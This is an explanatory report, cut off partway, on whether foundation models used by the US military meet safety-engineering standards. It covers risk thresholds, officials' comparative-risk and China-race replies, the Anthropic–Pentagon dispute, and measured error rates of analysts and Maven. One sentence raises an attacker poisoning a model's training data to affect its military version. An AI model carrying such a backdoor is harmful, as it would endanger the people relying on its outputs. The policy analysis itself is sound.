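# "Compared to what?" and "China will not wait": replies to safety critiques of foundation models in defense

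## What standard are foundation models said to fall short of?

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that is trained on a broad body of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Armed forces have begun to use these models in intelligence work, including translating intercepted messages, and AI companies propose them for decision support, surveillance and defense against drones. Safety engineers object that nobody has shown the models to be fit for such work by the methods used for other equipment that lives depend on. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West make this objection most fully in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025). They argue that AI developers have replaced established safety methods with looser ones of their own, and that talk of an arms race with China has served to justify this. Both work at the AI Now Institute,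 a research organization critical of the large technology companies, and Khlaaf has led safety audits of AI systems.

The argument depends on a few terms from safety engineering. Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe, secure and reliable for a stated use. Certification is an authority's formal decision that the system meets set requirements and may enter service. For a new airliner, the manufacturer's tests and analyses are assurance, and the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the design is certification. Engineers often present assurance as a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. What counts as acceptable depends on the risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act before anyone uses the system.

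Many of the US rules come from the Department of Defense, which has also gone by the name Department of War since September 2025 under an executive order from President Trump. The older name still controls in statutes until Congress changes them, according to the Federal Register's *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025). The House passed a bill in July 2026 that would make that change, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026), but a November draft bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), keeps the old name.

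### How engineers set a bar

The usual question, "How safe is safe enough?", comes from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. From 1969 on he searched historical data for risks that society had already accepted in return for some benefit, and asked what those choices implied for new technologies. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 per million people, which he took to be the ordinary risk of daily life. He also proposed a far lower design target, about a hundredth of the risk everyone faces from natural hazards. Khlaaf and Myers West quote this target both as 10⁻⁸ and as 0.1 deaths per year per million people. These figures differ by a factor of ten, but even the higher one is a thousand times stricter than the limit.

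Starr distinguished the technical work of estimating a risk from the public choice of how much of it to tolerate. He held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with the estimate. He also saw that the choice depends on how people weigh different harms. For example, disabling one person for a year may seem worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, though the total number of days lost is the same.

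Engineers who build protective systems often express a threshold as a safety integrity level, or SIL, which measures the chance that a safety function fails when it is needed. For example, a valve might stay open when the pressure is too high. At SIL 1 the function may fail between one time in 10 and one time in 100. SIL 2 runs from one in 100 to one in 1,000, SIL 3 from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and SIL 4 from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. If an unprotected plant would suffer a fatal explosion every 10 years, and the threshold is one every 50,000 years, the protection has to cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, which calls for SIL 3. Khlaaf and Myers West give these levels as an example of a proper threshold. They do not assign one to any military use of a foundation model, and it is not obvious how anyone would, since a model that summarizes reports all day is not a safety function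 that acts only in an emergency.

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), sets out a more general method. The current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), amends that edition. A program office first lists hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an unplanned event that kills or injures people or damages property or the environment. It then rates each hazard twice.

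The severity rating has four categories. "Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant harm to the environment or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. "Marginal" starts at one lost work day or $100,000, and "Negligible" is anything below that. The probability rating runs from "Frequent" down to "Improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. The two ratings together give a level of risk:

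| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone is never rated "Low". It can leave the first column only if engineers remove it altogether, which puts it at a sixth probability level, "Eliminated". Training and warnings don't count as removal, and for the two worst categories, engineers should also avoid relying on procedures and training alone. That bears on the common assurance that an analyst will check whatever a model produces. Khlaaf doubts that such checking works. In remarks that the AI Now Institute republished, she points out that when a model has drawn on thousands of data points,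 no person could sift through them to find the mistake.

*MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) adds a step for software that assesses how bad the outcome could be and how much control the software has over the hardware. The result determines how much analysis and testing the software needs.

A "High" risk rating does not ban a system. The department defines acceptable risk as risk that the proper authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, and a designated official must accept it before the system exposes anyone to it. Engineers reduce risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. The military standard therefore leaves some room for urgency, but it requires every known hazard to be rated.

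### The numbers for nuclear weapons

The strictest numerical standards in US defense concern accidental nuclear detonation. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. Engineers call the conflict between these demands the "always/never" problem. Weaver, a systems engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that every device that prevents an unwanted detonation is also another part that could fail and disable the weapon when it is needed.

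The first numerical limits were loose. A Defense Department study in the 1950s assumed that the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as it accepts major earthquakes and similar disasters. It recommended a maximum probability of one in 100,000 per year for an accidental explosion of a hydrogen bomb, and one in 125 per year for an atomic bomb. Agencies disagreed about what such figures meant. Some assumed that a crash or fire had already happened and asked what the weapon would do. Others multiplied in the low probability of the crash, which makes any weapon look safer.

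Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that set requirements for US nuclear weapons, set limits on the probability of accidental detonation in a letter of March 14, 1968. The limits apply before a weapon receives its pre-arm signal, which must precede final arming and firing. In normal storage and operation, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a plane crash, it may not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces the letter's wording and also gives a version that counts any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT as a failure. Weaver gives the same two probabilities and another of Walske's rules. If the high explosive in a weapon goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash,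 the chance of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million. US weapons designers still follow essentially these limits.

Nobody could prove such numbers by testing. Too few weapons had been in accidents to yield useful statistics, and Wolfgang estimates that qualifying a part to one in a million would take tens or hundreds of thousands of samples, more than the laboratories would ever make. Sandia's engineers instead designed weapons whose failures they could predict. Barriers keep stray energy away from the detonators. The arming signal is unlike anything a short circuit or a commercial power line would supply, and vital components are supposed to break down in an accident before the barriers do. Engineers can also put two safeguards in series. If each has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million.

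Starr counted deaths per person per year, safety integrity levels are based on failures per demand, and Walske counted detonations per weapon or per accident. These measures cannot be converted into one another, and none applies directly to a language model that translates intercepts. The standard that foundation models are said to fall short of is therefore more a procedure than a number. The procedure is to state the use, set a threshold for it, and show with evidence that the system stays below that threshold.

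### What Khlaaf and Myers West object to

Three of their charges concern things that nobody has shown. The first is that foundation models lack requirements specific to an application. Military testers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does its intended job in its real surroundings without unacceptable risk. Both require a stated job, but developers train foundation models for general use. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. The remedy, as the AI Now Institute summarizes it, is to hold military AI to the same context-specific standards as other dangerous technologies.

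Without such requirements, developers fall back on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that scores on puzzles and generic tasks cannot substitute for evidence about command and control or target selection. They are equally critical of red-teaming, which in AI means probing a model for harmful outputs, because the testers have no specific military setting against which to judge harm. Their example from inside the Pentagon is Task Force Lima, which was meant to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defense. Its work ended with the creation of a new cell for rapid experimentation, and the department gave few details of how that cell would test anything. The Pentagon does have some guidance. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which lists acquisition policy documents, has a February 2025 entry for a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems.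 But Khlaaf and Myers West object mainly to the lack of thresholds for given uses, which are different from advice on how to test.

The critics also object that companies set the existing thresholds themselves. The companies therefore both estimate the risk and decide how much of it is acceptable, two jobs that Starr's division of labor separates. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a company policy on severe risks from its models, derives a safety target from a safety case. In established practice the target comes first, and the safety case has to show that the system meets it. Other developers promise in their frameworks that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define a catastrophe or give a probability.

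This is a fair complaint, but the history behind it is more complicated than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. They credit US safety thresholds largely to broad democratic deliberation, whereas the Walske limits came in a letter from a committee of military and civilian officials. Walske's committee set the numbers and the weapons laboratories had to meet them, which supports a narrower principle, that the people who build a system should not also choose its limit.

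An authority could answer all three charges without changing any model. It could pick one narrow use, write the requirements for it, set a threshold and run the tests, and a model might pass.

The fourth charge concerns limits of the models themselves, which new paperwork would not fix. Khlaaf and Myers West hold that foundation models fail in ways that are unlike human failures and that engineers cannot predict, so they reject average human performance as the threshold. The models are nondeterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. Training for general tasks widens the range of possible failures, and war creates situations that the training data did not contain. Errors may also build up when one system feeds another. The Israeli military has used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that such models are weak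 in Arabic, and the results may pass into separate systems that recommend targets. Security is a further problem, because commercial and military versions of a model are not cleanly separate, and an attacker who corrupts the training data of one may affect the other.

The evidence for this charge consists of examples, not failure rates on military tasks. Khlaaf and Myers West also overstate it in places. They write that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the distribution of their training data. Taken literally, that is too strong for the models of late 2026. The claim that matters for safety is more modest and harder to dismiss. Nobody can explain where a language model will go wrong in the way that Sandia's engineers can explain why a weapon's vital parts should fail before its barriers do. This also weakens the tests, because a good score on one set of cases is a poor guide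 to the next set if the failures follow no known pattern.

AI Now continued the argument in 2026 with *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a report published with Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war. On Democracy Now!, Khlaaf described the report as an attempt to demystify the terms used for military AI. In a podcast that AI Now listed in September, she argued that these systems are far less reliable than their marketing suggests, especially in combat. In her November contribution to AI Now's *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026), she returned to the starting point of the 2025 paper, that a field of risk assessment with rigorous standards and methods already exists.

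Defense officials and vendors have two replies. The comparative-risk reply is that a model should be compared with the people and software it would assist or replace, and that those people and software don't meet these standards either. The competitive-necessity reply is that waiting for proof lets China get ahead, and that falling behind is more dangerous than fielding a less assured system.

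## What do defense officials and vendors say in reply?

Officials and vendors rarely make either reply in full. They make parts of it in testimony, memos, interviews and panel discussions, and many of their claims are about AI in general, not foundation models. A program that spots trucks in drone video and a language model that summarizes intercepted calls fail in different ways, so a good record with one is weak evidence about the other.

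Much of the public case comes from two Pentagon officials, Emil Michael and Cameron Stanley. Michael, a former Uber executive, is under secretary of war for research and engineering. Stanley is the chief digital and AI officer, and his office is part of Michael's organization. The vendors include Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, a platform US forces use for targeting and command.

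### The comparative-risk reply

Stanley's case against relying on human analysts comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), for a House subcommittee hearing in May, describes analysts who spent 16-hour days watching video feeds for tiny anomalies. It argues that the volume, repetition and fatigue made this an ideal job for AI, which can search large datasets faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone. He was blunter about the analysts when he spoke at a Palantir conference. "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things," he said, according to Pirate Wires' *How the Military Is Using Palantir*.

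This is a direct claim that AI beats human analysts, but it concerns computer vision, software that recognizes objects in images. Stanley gave no error rate for the analysts or for the software. He also compared the AI with an analyst working alone, although the department plans for the two to work together.

Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, made the same comparison for autonomous weapons in January 2021. He expected them to make fewer mistakes than people do in battle and so cause fewer casualties. Dastin and Dave's *US commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* quotes him as calling it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". The word "hypothesis" makes his claim more careful than most later versions, since pursuing a hypothesis means testing it. In earlier remarks reported by Breaking Defense (2019), he accused opponents of such weapons of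 accepting more American and civilian deaths to prevent a weapon that might never exist.

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, compares AI with older weapons. He argued on Fox News in December 2025 that there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology" (Thubron, *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*). His favorite example is a land mine that can't tell a school bus full of children from Russian armor. He calls it "an abdication of responsibility" to refuse technology that could do better, according to Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*. The example works because an ordinary mine already kills without any human decision, so it is very easy to improve on. It does not show that AI would improve on decisions now made by trained people. A mine that recognizes vehicles also does not need a language model.

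Michael has come closer to making the reply for language models. In a public interview, the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), the host asked him about hallucinations, the false statements that a language model presents as fact, on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models. Michael answered that "there's risks in everything", that the department offers training and has clear policies, and that the same rules apply to a web browser. He said that the platform had one and a half million users and that 50,000 people had signed up for an hour of training, which is about one user in 30. The browser comparison is weak because a browser displays pages that somebody else wrote, while a language model composes new text that may be wrong. Michael did limit his answer to the average employee and excluded the forces in combat.

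Most figures that officials and vendors offer measure speed. Michael said that a language model could cut the work on a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Stanley credited Maven and a related data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that US forces in that war had made more than twice as many strikes per day as in earlier conflicts of that scale, according to Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*. Speed is valuable in war, but none of these figures is an error rate. If the number of strikes doubles and the error rate stays the same, the number of mistaken strikes also doubles.

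The complaint about older software is mostly that it is slow and awkward. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon's earlier technology programs were too often "obsolete upon arrival" or solved the wrong problem. Even good computer vision was of little use to analysts who worked from PowerPoint slides and turned between eight disconnected screens. Stephen Ehikian, chief executive of the software company C3 AI, made a similar point about shipbuilding in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025), the transcript of a panel on AI and China. He said that a submarine yard schedules its work with hundreds of spreadsheets, and that one absent worker can force the staff to redo the schedules.

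Neither man argued that the old tools were unsafe, or that they had escaped the tests that critics want for foundation models, and the reply depends on that claim. Stanley's history also partly supports the critics. The Maven team first assumed AI would work once soldiers had it, but found that it did not, even though the software could detect cars and people. Performance depended on everything around the model, which is why military testers insist on validation in real surroundings.

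It is also unclear which tasks language models now do. Michael says that specialists draw up target lists independently of AI, and that AI helps only with matters such as the timing of strikes, orders and supplies. But *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts AI "at the heart of American warfighting" and reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in the Iran war. Katrina Manson, who has reported on Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that language models, including Claude, had greatly increased the volume of targeting. She described an Army targeter clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the system had selected them. Without agreement on which tasks the models do, nobody can compare them with the people who did those tasks before.

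In its strongest form, the comparative-risk reply runs as follows:

1. The people and software that do a task today will go on doing it while engineers test a model, so the real choice is between them and the model.
2. Those people and that software make serious mistakes, and much of the software never met the standards that critics apply to foundation models.
3. A foundation model, with people using it as planned, would make no more serious mistakes on the same task.
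4. A system is safe enough to use if it is no worse than what it replaces.
5. Therefore, the military may use the model for that task before the model meets the full standard.

The claim that a model would make no more mistakes than the people and tools that do the work now requires measuring their performance. Stanley's testimony contains no such measurement. He and Luckey also assume that "no worse" is good enough, which is a judgment about acceptable risk, not a fact about AI. The argument applies to one task at a time, so it may succeed for the first draft of a report to Congress and fail for a list of targets.

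### The competitive-necessity reply

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made this reply bluntly in a January 9 AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026). He told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not explain how he had weighed the two risks or define alignment, which usually means how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and told the department to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war". He also set a 30-day target for deploying new models and created a board that can waive some requirements.

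Hegseth repeated the message that month in a speech at SpaceX, saying that barriers to data sharing, testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He seems to count testing itself among the obstacles, because in the memo he lists testing and certification alongside "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". On its own, the remark in the speech could mean only that he wanted faster tests.

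One serious argument in these replies is that soldiers may die because a better tool is still in testing, so a full account of risk has to include those deaths along with any that a faulty tool causes. Hegseth's memo covers only the risk of delay. He ordered metrics for deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but none for errors. The closest is a benchmark for "model objectivity", which he tied to keeping ideological "tuning" out of the models.

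Hegseth wrote of adversaries without naming China, but others do name it. On the Reagan Foundation panel, Michael said that the United States was ahead in AI because of its companies and chips, but had to stay ahead because China can direct effort from the top and put more people on the problem. Horacio Rozanski, chief executive of the contractor Booz Allen, said "we cannot slow down" and called the Chinese "more reckless than we are". According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Sankar argues that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China and blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy. In March 2026 he said again that the United States had lost deterrence, as Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026) reported, but in the same month he told Fox News that the strikes on Iran had proved America's "deterrent capability".

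The argument is older than the Trump administration's current AI policy, and Democrats have made it too. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence under the 2019 defense authorization act, and Work was its vice chairman. In 2021 the commission advised against a global ban on autonomous weapons because Russian or Chinese promises "likely would be empty ones", according to The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021). Chapter 4 of the commission's report nevertheless endorsed the Pentagon's policy that human judgment must be involved in decisions to take life. Kathleen Hicks, President Biden's deputy defense secretary, argued in August 2023 for cheap autonomous systems "to stay ahead", according to the National Defense University's *Autonomous Weapons Are the Moral Choice*.

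In October 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, warned that the United States risked "squandering our hard-earned lead" unless it deployed AI faster than its rivals. He said it could have better models and still lose to a competitor that deployed its own sooner. He agreed with Hegseth on this, but he also argued that safety and trust speed up adoption, because people are slow to use systems they doubt. In his view, part of the supposed tradeoff between speed and assurance therefore does not exist. His example was the early railroads, where safety standards allowed trains to run faster.

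Supporters of the reply also disagree about where China's strength lies. Rozanski thinks it lies in adoption, and pointed to the number of models developers have built on Alibaba's Qwen. Stanley told Congress that US forces excel at adoption and fielding, and that adversaries can win only by controlling the means of producing AI, such as energy and computing power. If Stanley is right, a few months of extra testing may matter less than a shortage of energy or computing power.

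Michael's version comes with conditions. An adversary that uses AI with abandon "raises your risk tolerance naturally", he said at Hudson, and safety has become a "bugaboo" that stops progress. But he added that having the best AI gives the United States "a little bit more decision space" to adopt it at a reasonable pace. The country would take much more risk if it had to fight that night, he said, and would use AI very differently in a major conflict over Taiwan. By his account, the size of the US lead is a reason for patience in peacetime. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who would command US forces in a war over Taiwan, wants rapid adoption and heavy reliance on machines for defense, but he also told the Reagan panel, "Don't lose human agency over the offensive operations."

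The full argument has these steps:

1. China is putting AI to military use quickly, and will not slow down because the United States does.
2. Waiting for the assurance that safety engineers want would cost the United States a significant part of its lead.
3. That loss would make war or defeat more likely, and the expected harm is greater than the expected harm from less assured models.
4. No quicker or narrower kind of testing would prevent most of the harm from those models and still preserve the lead.
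5. Therefore, the United States should field the models now and accept the remaining risk.

Expected harm here means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The comparison must be limited to the particular delay in question. If testing takes three months, the harm to count is from the lead the United States would lose in those three months, not from everything it would lose if China became dominant. The argument can still apply if a model is worse than the people it replaces. That is the case in which the argument is needed, because if a model were already safer than current practice, the Pentagon would have reason to use it even without a rival.

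### Speed and assurance in NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, is less one-sided than Hegseth's memo. It replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024 and set four aims. Under "adoption", agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". "Adaptation" means fitting commercial and open-source AI to its intended use. Under "assurance", agencies must test and validate the AI they adopt and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Under "accountability", commanders and agency heads remain answerable for lawful use.

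The definitions are close to what Khlaaf and Myers West ask for. Reliability means that a system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions, so someone has to state the requirements and conditions first. Robustness extends this to circumstances outside the intended ones. But Trump set no risk threshold. He also gave agencies 120 days both to speed up the purchase of new models and to submit standard test methods for review, so faster buying could begin before anyone had published the methods.

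In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz take the assurance language seriously. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads the directive as requiring both speed and safeguards, not trading one for the other. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change, and mainly doubts whether the administration will carry out the directive. For cases where speed and safeguards conflict, Hegseth's memo ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of a misaligned model, while Trump's directive does not rank the two.

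### Officials and vendors who disagree

Craig Martell, who held Stanley's job under Biden, warned in 2023 against military use of language models without effective ways to validate their output. He told the DEF CON hacker conference that fluent text leads people to overrate a model's reasoning, and that checking the output by hand is hard mental work. He wanted "acceptability conditions" for each setting, like those for self-driving cars, according to The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military*. Models have improved a lot since then, so his account of their weaknesses is dated, but safety engineers still demand such conditions.

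The sharpest dissent of 2026 came from Anthropic, a vendor that had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. In a later dispute over the contract's terms, the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Only the refusal on weapons rested on reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on for the critical judgment that professional troops show every day. Stanley and Work make the same comparison with human performance but reach the opposite conclusion. Amodei gave no failure rates either.

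His objection is much narrower than the one from Khlaaf and Myers West. He supports partly autonomous weapons, thinks that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defense, and had no objection to the military using Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. He also wrote that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable. Others at the company had a wider worry. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, one official said that Anthropic had not validated Claude for compiling target lists and could not see how the military was using it. In the same article, a former senior military official suggested that the pace of deployment might explain why the Pentagon had not taken steps to keep its users' judgment sharp.

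Michael first responded by calling Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military himself, as Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported. A week later he gave Pirate Wires (2026) a more substantial answer, describing two cases he had put to Anthropic. In the first, hundreds of drones attack a base at night, and an AI system could destroy them with a laser. In the second, hypersonic missiles arrive with 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a person to act. By his account, Anthropic allowed the first case and, for the second, suggested that he call whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic called this account "patently false".

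"Compared to what?" is a good question in cases where no person could react in time, because the alternative to an automated defense is then no defense, and even an unreliable system may be better than that. But these cases do not show that the system should be a language model. Michael spoke of AI that distinguishes decoys from warheads, a narrow task for which engineers could build and test a specialized program.

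His main objection, however, was that the government already has laws, policies and safety qualification tests, and a private company should not have a veto over them. This fits the principle that the people who build a system should not also choose its risk limit. But letting the Pentagon choose that limit does not produce the missing evidence about how often the model fails.

The government's lawyers nearly conceded that such evidence is hard to get. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the talks collapsed, and the company sued. At a hearing in July 2026, the lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They used this argument to justify distrusting Anthropic,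 but if it is true, it applies equally to the other companies' models. Michael said in June that the department had already moved about two-thirds or more of Anthropic's work to those models.

The courts split on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Both cases concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier, and neither settled whether Claude is reliable enough for the uses Amodei had refused.

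## How often do human analysts and older military software get it wrong?

Testing the comparative-risk reply requires a baseline, which is a measurement of how well the existing people or system perform the task. Researchers, auditors and military testers have measured a few baselines, but the results vary too much from task to task to support any general claim that AI performs better or worse than people.

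### Forecasts by intelligence analysts

The most careful measurement of intelligence analysts' accuracy doesn't fit Stanley's picture of people who get lazy and miss things. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian government unit made between 2005 and 2011. Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, reports that the unit covered the Middle East and Africa. Its analysts gave each of these forecasts a numerical probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Subject experts then tracked what happened.

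The Canadian analysts were right 94% of the time, if a probability above one half counts as a prediction that the event will happen. A more demanding measure is the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The analysts scored 0.074. Their main fault was expressing more doubt than their record justified. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

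About a fifth of the numeric forecasts had outcomes too ambiguous to score cleanly, and roughly 16% of all forecasts had no number. When Mandel and Barnes added each group back with middling values, the score rose only to 0.090 and 0.097. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 more forecasts, of which they could score 2,013. It again found that the analysts had good accuracy but were underconfident, and it found no support for the idea that they had simply faced easy questions.

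These results come from one country, and intelligence organizations seldom keep such records of their accuracy. Accuracy is harder to judge in the US. Researchers there asked people to infer probabilities from the wording of intelligence reports, then compared those probabilities with forecasts from a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. The commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* points out that the inferred probabilities closely followed the readers' own opinions, so they may reflect those opinions rather than the content of the reports.

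Language models have been catching up with the best human forecasters on public questions. On ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best model in October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, while superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, had 0.081. The institute's trend line at that time projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026. Neither score can be compared with the Canadian 0.074, because the Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. A fair comparison would give a model and an intelligence unit the same questions and the same secret reporting. Until someone does that, the Canadian figures are a reason not to assume that human forecasters are easy to beat.

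### Routine slips, and the people who check for them

Much of the work that officials want to hand over is more routine than forecasting. The classic source of error rates for routine work is the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their method, known as THERP, breaks a job into small steps, gives each step a basic probability of error, and then adjusts it for stress, experience and other conditions. Some of the basic values are:

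| Step | Basic probability of error |
|---|---|
| Misreading a digital display | 1 in 1,000 |
| Misreading an analog meter | 3 in 1,000 |
| Missing another person's error in a routine check, with written materials | 1 in 10 |
| Missing it without written materials | 1 in 5 |
| Control room crew failing to diagnose an emergency within 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| Failing to diagnose it within 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |

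Swain and Guttmann relied heavily on expert judgment because they had little measured data, and they wrote for nuclear control rooms, not intelligence cells. They still describe a useful pattern, in which people are quite reliable at simple steps, much worse under time pressure, and poor at catching other people's mistakes. This supports the complaint about human error, but it also weakens the assurance that a person will check a model's output.

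Adding a reviewer also gives less protection than multiplying the two people's error rates would imply. Suppose an analyst and a reviewer each miss a given kind of mistake one time in 100. If they fail independently, both miss it one time in 10,000. But a reviewer who has seen the analyst's answer tends to repeat the analyst's error. Under what THERP calls high dependence, the reviewer's chance of failing once the analyst has failed is (1 + N)/2, where N is the reviewer's basic error rate. Here that is 0.505, so both miss the mistake about one time in 200. The same reasoning applies to a person who reviews a model's summary without reading the original documents.

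### Recognizing objects in images

Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow, according to figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and York (2024) reports in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. These figures contradict a member of the Maven team who, recalling a friendly-fire attack he had witnessed in 2011, told Katrina Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Kraus (2026) quotes the remark in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book.

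Kraus recounts that early versions did even worse in Somalia, where more than half of their detections were wrong. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. An accuracy figure from one theater is therefore not a baseline for another. This is what Khlaaf and Myers West mean when they ask for use-specific requirements.

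Maven has changed a lot since 2024, but the military has mostly published figures for its speed. Whitworth (2025), *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, covers a May 2025 speech by the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Maven's image recognition. He said that nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, but that the best measure of the year was how quickly the models reached a conclusion. He said their delays had improved by 80%. He also said that a targeting cell of 20 people had matched the output of one with more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, which doesn't show how often either cell made mistakes.

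The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is more confident. Its *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* argues that the system can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigor or the quality of judgment, but it supports this with productivity figures. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, however, Manson said that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on drones, although the algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. According to the public figures, which are more than two years old, trained people still identify vehicles better than software does.

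A program that is worse than people on average can still help if it makes different mistakes. During one live raid, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. If soldiers overlooked 16% of the tanks in a set of images, an algorithm overlooked 40%, and their misses were independent, the two together would overlook only 6.4%. In practice, snow and camouflage hinder both, so the gain would be smaller. Combining their detections would also combine their false alarms.

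The comparison also changes when no analyst would have looked at the images. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded footage that nobody reviewed. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Analysts miss 100% of what is in images they never view, so even mediocre software would miss less. But software can also introduce errors that leaving the images unviewed would not, such as mistaking a farm truck for a missile launcher. For this task the comparative-risk reply holds only if someone verifies what the software flags before anyone acts on it.

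### When older software failed

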